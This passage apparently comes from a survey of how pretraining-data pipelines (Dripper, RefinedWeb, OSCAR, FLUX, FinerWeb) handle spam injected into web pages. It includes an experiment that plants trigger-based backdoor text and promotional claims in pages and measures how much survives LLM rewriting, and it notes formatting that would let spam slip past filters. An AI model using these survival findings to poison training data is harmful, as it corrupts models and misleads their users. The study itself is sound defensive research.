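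When the software prepares the HTML, it removes some injected spam but can make the rest harder to detect. It first deletes certain elements, including page headers and sidebars, along with any links an intruder has put there. It also strips every HTML attribute except `class` and `id`. If a casino link carries `display:none` in its own tag, this removes the clearest sign that the link was hidden, so the model has to judge the link by its words and position. A developer could delete such hidden elements beforehand, but some genuine pages also hide text until a reader clicks to reveal it.

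Computing time is another problem. Dripper processes about three pages per second on one A100, a processor widely used for AI. At that speed, the roughly 300 billion pages in Common Crawl would take about 27 million processor hours.

*AICC* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) reduces this by grouping pages from the same site that share a template. A model labels one page from each group, and software turns those labels into rules for the other pages. The model therefore reads only about 0.4% of the pages, which would take around 110,000 hours at Dripper's speed.

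On a hacked site, the result could depend on which page the model reads. If it reads a clean article, the model's rule might keep everything in the main column, including casino links that an intruder has added to other articles. If it reads a hacked page, the rule might remove the links wherever they appear in the same position. The software picks pages with varied and deeply nested HTML, so it might pick a hacked page more often than a random choice would.

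The system keeps or drops whole blocks, so the half-sentence about DFY Links would stay unless the system dropped the whole paragraph. The system may also show the model only the first 200 characters of a long paragraph.

### Treating comments separately and comparing snapshots

Graf and colleagues propose three further defences but don't test them. The first is comment-aware extraction, which would either delete comments or filter them separately from the article. This should be fairly practical, since WordPress runs most of the pages with comments and many comment sections therefore probably have similar HTML. Deleting every comment would also remove genuine political opinion, such as residents' complaints about losing the library. Separate filtering would keep some of that opinion, but it would need a way to tell residents from spammers.

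Their second proposal is to give less weight to pages where anyone can comment without an account. This would be simple, but it would penalise the article for the website's comment settings. Small newspapers and personal blogs might lose the most.

The third is to compare snapshots of the same page over time and flag those with new comments. The same comparison might work for casino links. If the library report has the same 400 words in March and April but eighty extra links in April, a developer could keep only the text that appears in both copies. This suits spam that comes and goes, as much of it did on the Indonesian pages.

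Keeping only the text shared by a page's snapshots fails if the spam was already in the earliest one, or if the crawler stored the page only once. It can also remove genuine changes. If the newspaper first reported the vote as six to five and later corrected it to seven to four, this method would delete the correction. Links that stay for years, like those on the OutRage! website, would soon be in every new snapshot, so the developer would need a copy from before the hack.

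Graf and colleagues also suggest that website owners require accounts, limit how fast people can post, or use moderation tools that flag repetitive comments. These measures would keep some spam off the page but wouldn't remove it from older copies in the archive.

### Removing bad lines

After extraction, some pipelines check the text line by line. In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) report that Trafilatura left menu items and social media counters in the text, so they removed lines that were mostly capital letters, contained only numbers or a single word, or were counters such as "3 likes". They also edited short lines containing phrases such as "Read more".

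If the flagged lines made up more than 5% of a document's words, they discarded the whole document. Suppose an article has 800 words and the rules flag 60 words of spam:

60 / (800 + 60) = 7.0%

By this point the software has identified the spam and could delete only that, but it discards the article too. An 800-word article is kept only if it has at most 42 flagged words. The limit is 21 for the 400-word library report, or seven three-word casino links, and five for a 100-word council notice.

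None of the rules checks for casino vocabulary, so the outcome can depend on how the spammer formats the links. The rules would flag "BEST CASINO BONUS" because it is in capitals, and eighty such links would get the report removed from the corpus. If the same links were in lower case, they would pass, and the corpus would keep both the report and the spam.

*Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (Abadji, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, 2022) describes a gentler method for OSCAR, a multilingual corpus. It removes unbroken runs of short lines at the top and bottom of a document and keeps the rest. This would work well on the library page because its links are at both ends.

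Abadji and colleagues acknowledge that one long line at each end of the page defeats the trimming. If the spammer puts a full sentence about a welcome bonus above the first block of links and another below the second, the trimming stops at those sentences and all the links stay. Another filter then discards documents with more short lines than long ones. It would discard this page, which has eighty links and about a dozen long lines, and the report would be lost with the spam. If the spammer instead ran the links together into two long lines, the trimming and the filter would both keep everything.

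OSCAR also stores a language label for each line. Earlier versions sorted individual lines by language, so an English article and Indonesian spam from the same page could end up in different parts of the corpus. Abadji and colleagues changed this because it split up multilingual documents. A developer could still use the labels to remove foreign-language spam from an article, but they wouldn't help with English spam on an English page.

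### FLUX and the 5% limit

A newer pipeline, *FLUX* (March 2026), aims to cut bad lines instead of rejecting whole documents. Its eleven types of line rule cover things such as cookie notices, login forms, dates and menus. None is specifically for spam, although the menu rule would catch casino links separated by vertical bars. Like RefinedWeb, FLUX still rejects a document if line cleaning removes more than 5% of its words.

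In a test on 10,000 archive files, this limit rejected 6.5 million documents, about one in seven of those that had passed every other filter, and 37.9 million remained. The rejected documents averaged about 460 tokens, compared with 990 for those that remained. In total, they contained 3.0 billion tokens, more than twice the 1.4 billion that the line rules themselves removed. The paper doesn't report how many of them contained injected spam.

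The limit is meant to exclude documents too contaminated to be useful. That makes sense if cutting lines leaves gaps in the text, but the library report would still be complete without the links at its top and bottom. A limit that ignored lines cut from there could keep such articles.

FLUX would reject many hacked pages before cleaning their lines, because it first applies several filters to whole documents. One rejects any document in which more than 30% of the lines are duplicates. If the library page has the same forty links at the top and bottom, with eleven lines of journalism in between, 40 of its 91 lines are duplicates, or 44%, so FLUX would reject the page before it could cut the links. The repetition filters rejected 14.9 million documents in the test, more than any other group of quality filters.

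To see what each part contributed, the developers compared four versions of the pipeline, using models with 530 million parameters:

| Version | Tokens left after deduplication | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Address and language filters only | 42.4 billion | 41.76% |
| With document-level filters, including a banned-word list | 23.4 billion | 44.24% |
| With line cleaning, the 5% limit and another quality filter | 21.0 billion | 44.68% |
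| Without the banned-word list, with more line rules (FLUX) | 27.2 billion | 45.45% |

The comparable versions of two other pipelines, DCLM and FineWeb, kept 24.8 and 24.5 billion tokens and scored 44.40% and 44.31%.

The paper attributes the improvement largely to cutting lines instead of rejecting whole documents. But the amount of text fell when the developers first introduced line cleaning, along with the 5% limit and another quality filter. It rose only when they dropped the banned-word list and added more line rules. Since line rules can only remove text, most of the recovered text must have come from dropping the list. None of the eleven types of rule checks for the banned words, so a page with one pornographic link could now keep both the article and the link.

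*From Data to Device* (Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues, 2026) describes ELMOD, a German and English language model. Its developers discard a German document only if more than 0.5% of its words are on the banned list, so an 800-word article can contain up to four such words and still be kept. This rule keeps articles that contain a little spam but doesn't remove the spam from them.

With its final classifiers, FLUX kept 50 billion tokens from one Common Crawl snapshot, while DCLM kept 40 billion. A model with 3 billion parameters scored 51.9% on benchmarks after training on FLUX's text, compared with 50.5% for DCLM's and 48.8% for FineWeb's. Part of this gain may come from a classifier that favours documents similar to the benchmarks' training questions. The results show that developers can keep more text without lowering benchmark scores, but not that the additional text includes cleaned-up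 hacked articles.

### Classifying single lines

A trained classifier could recognise spam that fixed rules miss. For *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025), Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter had GPT-4o mini examine 20,000 documents from FineWeb line by line and describe what was wrong with low-quality lines. They grouped the descriptions into nine categories and trained a smaller model to apply them to 10 billion tokens.

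Models with the GPT-2 architecture learned faster from the filtered text. Even with up to 25% less data, they also scored higher on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short passage.

This approach seems well suited to the library page. A classifier could learn to recognise "best casino bonus" as an advert regardless of capital letters and remove the line without rejecting the report. It should also catch a full sentence about a welcome bonus, which OSCAR's trimming misses.

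It would have more trouble with the sentence in Dan Kennedy's book review, because only half of it is spam. It might also remove lines that are badly written but valuable as evidence, such as an angry remark from the protest outside the council meeting. HellaSwag scores wouldn't reveal either mistake.

### Cutting passages that appear on many pages

Spammers reuse text, so deduplication can remove spam without identifying it as spam. After discarding near-identical documents, Penedo and colleagues searched RefinedWeb for passages of at least 50 tokens that appeared word for word in more than one document. They cut out every copy and kept the rest of each document.

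If an intruder had put the same forty links on several newspaper articles, deleting text that repeats across pages could remove the links and leave the articles. This would work less well if the intruder varied the order of the links or mixed in different keywords on each page. It could also miss an advert shorter than 50 tokens.

The method can also remove genuine political text. If two newspapers quote the same long statement by the mayor in otherwise different articles, the method could delete the statement from both. Removing every copy is especially harmful when the text is an official statement, because its exact wording may matter.

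Penedo and colleagues also tried leaving repeated passages in the text but excluding them from the loss. On the library page, the casino links would stay in the model's input, but the model wouldn't be trained to predict them after the account of the protest. This would remove the main way the model could link the article to the spam. After small tests, they chose to cut the passages instead, partly because text excluded from the loss takes up training time without teaching the model much directly.

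### Rewriting pages with a language model

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested what this does to injected text. They planted four kinds of text in pages that had passed all the filters, using 257 to 310 pages for each kind. They then split each page into pieces of up to 225 words and told GPT-4o mini to paraphrase each piece in the style of Wikipedia.

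| Planted text | Still present after rewriting |
|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | 1.2% of pages |
| A question repeated word for word after a trigger | 1.0% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger: the trigger | 6.7% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger: the answer | 70.0% |
| Claim that one company is better than another | 65.3% |

A paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the meaning, which explains most of the pattern. Random characters have no meaning to keep, and a trigger works only if its exact wording survives. The claim that Boeing is better than Airbus has a meaning, so a faithful paraphrase should include it. GPT-4o mini had no instructions to check whether a claim was true or who wrote it.

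Rewriting can even make a planted opinion harder to find. The claim kept its question-and-answer form on 34.3% of the pages and survived without that form on another 31%, where it might read like part of the article. For example, a comment accusing a council candidate of corruption could become a neutral-sounding sentence in a report about her.

Filters can also miss absurd claims. In another test, Graf and colleagues planted a comment that gravity does not exist in Australia, and it passed every filter in the pipeline.

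The experiment didn't include casino links, which fall somewhere between random characters and opinions. A model that rewrites the whole library page would probably leave them out as irrelevant. But if it received forty links as a separate piece, it might turn them into a tidy paragraph about online slot machines. That paragraph would be more likely to pass later filters than the original links.

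For ELMOD, Gold and colleagues selected 83.9 billion tokens of German text that had scored just below their threshold for educational quality. They used a model to rewrite it in the style of expert textbooks, children's textbooks or blogs. The rewritten text came to 73.3 billion tokens, about 13% fewer, and worked about as well for training as text that had originally scored higher. They think the rewriting probably left out repetitive, colloquial and uneducational material.

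Rewriting could remove casino spam, but it could also change the framing of a genuine article, for example by explaining the council's budget in detail and mentioning the protest only briefly. It could also introduce errors, such as the wrong number of votes. Neither study measured how often either problem occurs when genuine text is rewritten.

### The trade-off between the two errors

Stricter settings usually remove more spam but also more journalism. The table shows the closest available measures of each error. Some of the lost text counted in the middle column was probably not worth keeping. A blank cell means none of these studies measured that error separately.

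| Method | Genuine text lost | Injected text kept |
|---|---|---|
| Resiliparse alone | 32% less usable text than with three tools combined | 71.9% of injected comments |
| Trafilatura alone | 52% less | |
| jusText alone | 56% less | |
| Language model that labels blocks (Dripper) | | |
| Deleting or separately filtering comments | | |
| Comparing snapshots over time | | |
| Trimming short lines at the top and bottom (OSCAR) | | |
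| Line rules with a 5% limit (FLUX) | About 15% of the documents that reached the limit | |
| Classifier for single lines (FinerWeb-10BT) | Up to 25% of the text | |
| Cutting repeated passages (RefinedWeb) | | |
| Rewriting by a language model | | 65.3% of fluent claims, 1.2% of garbled text |
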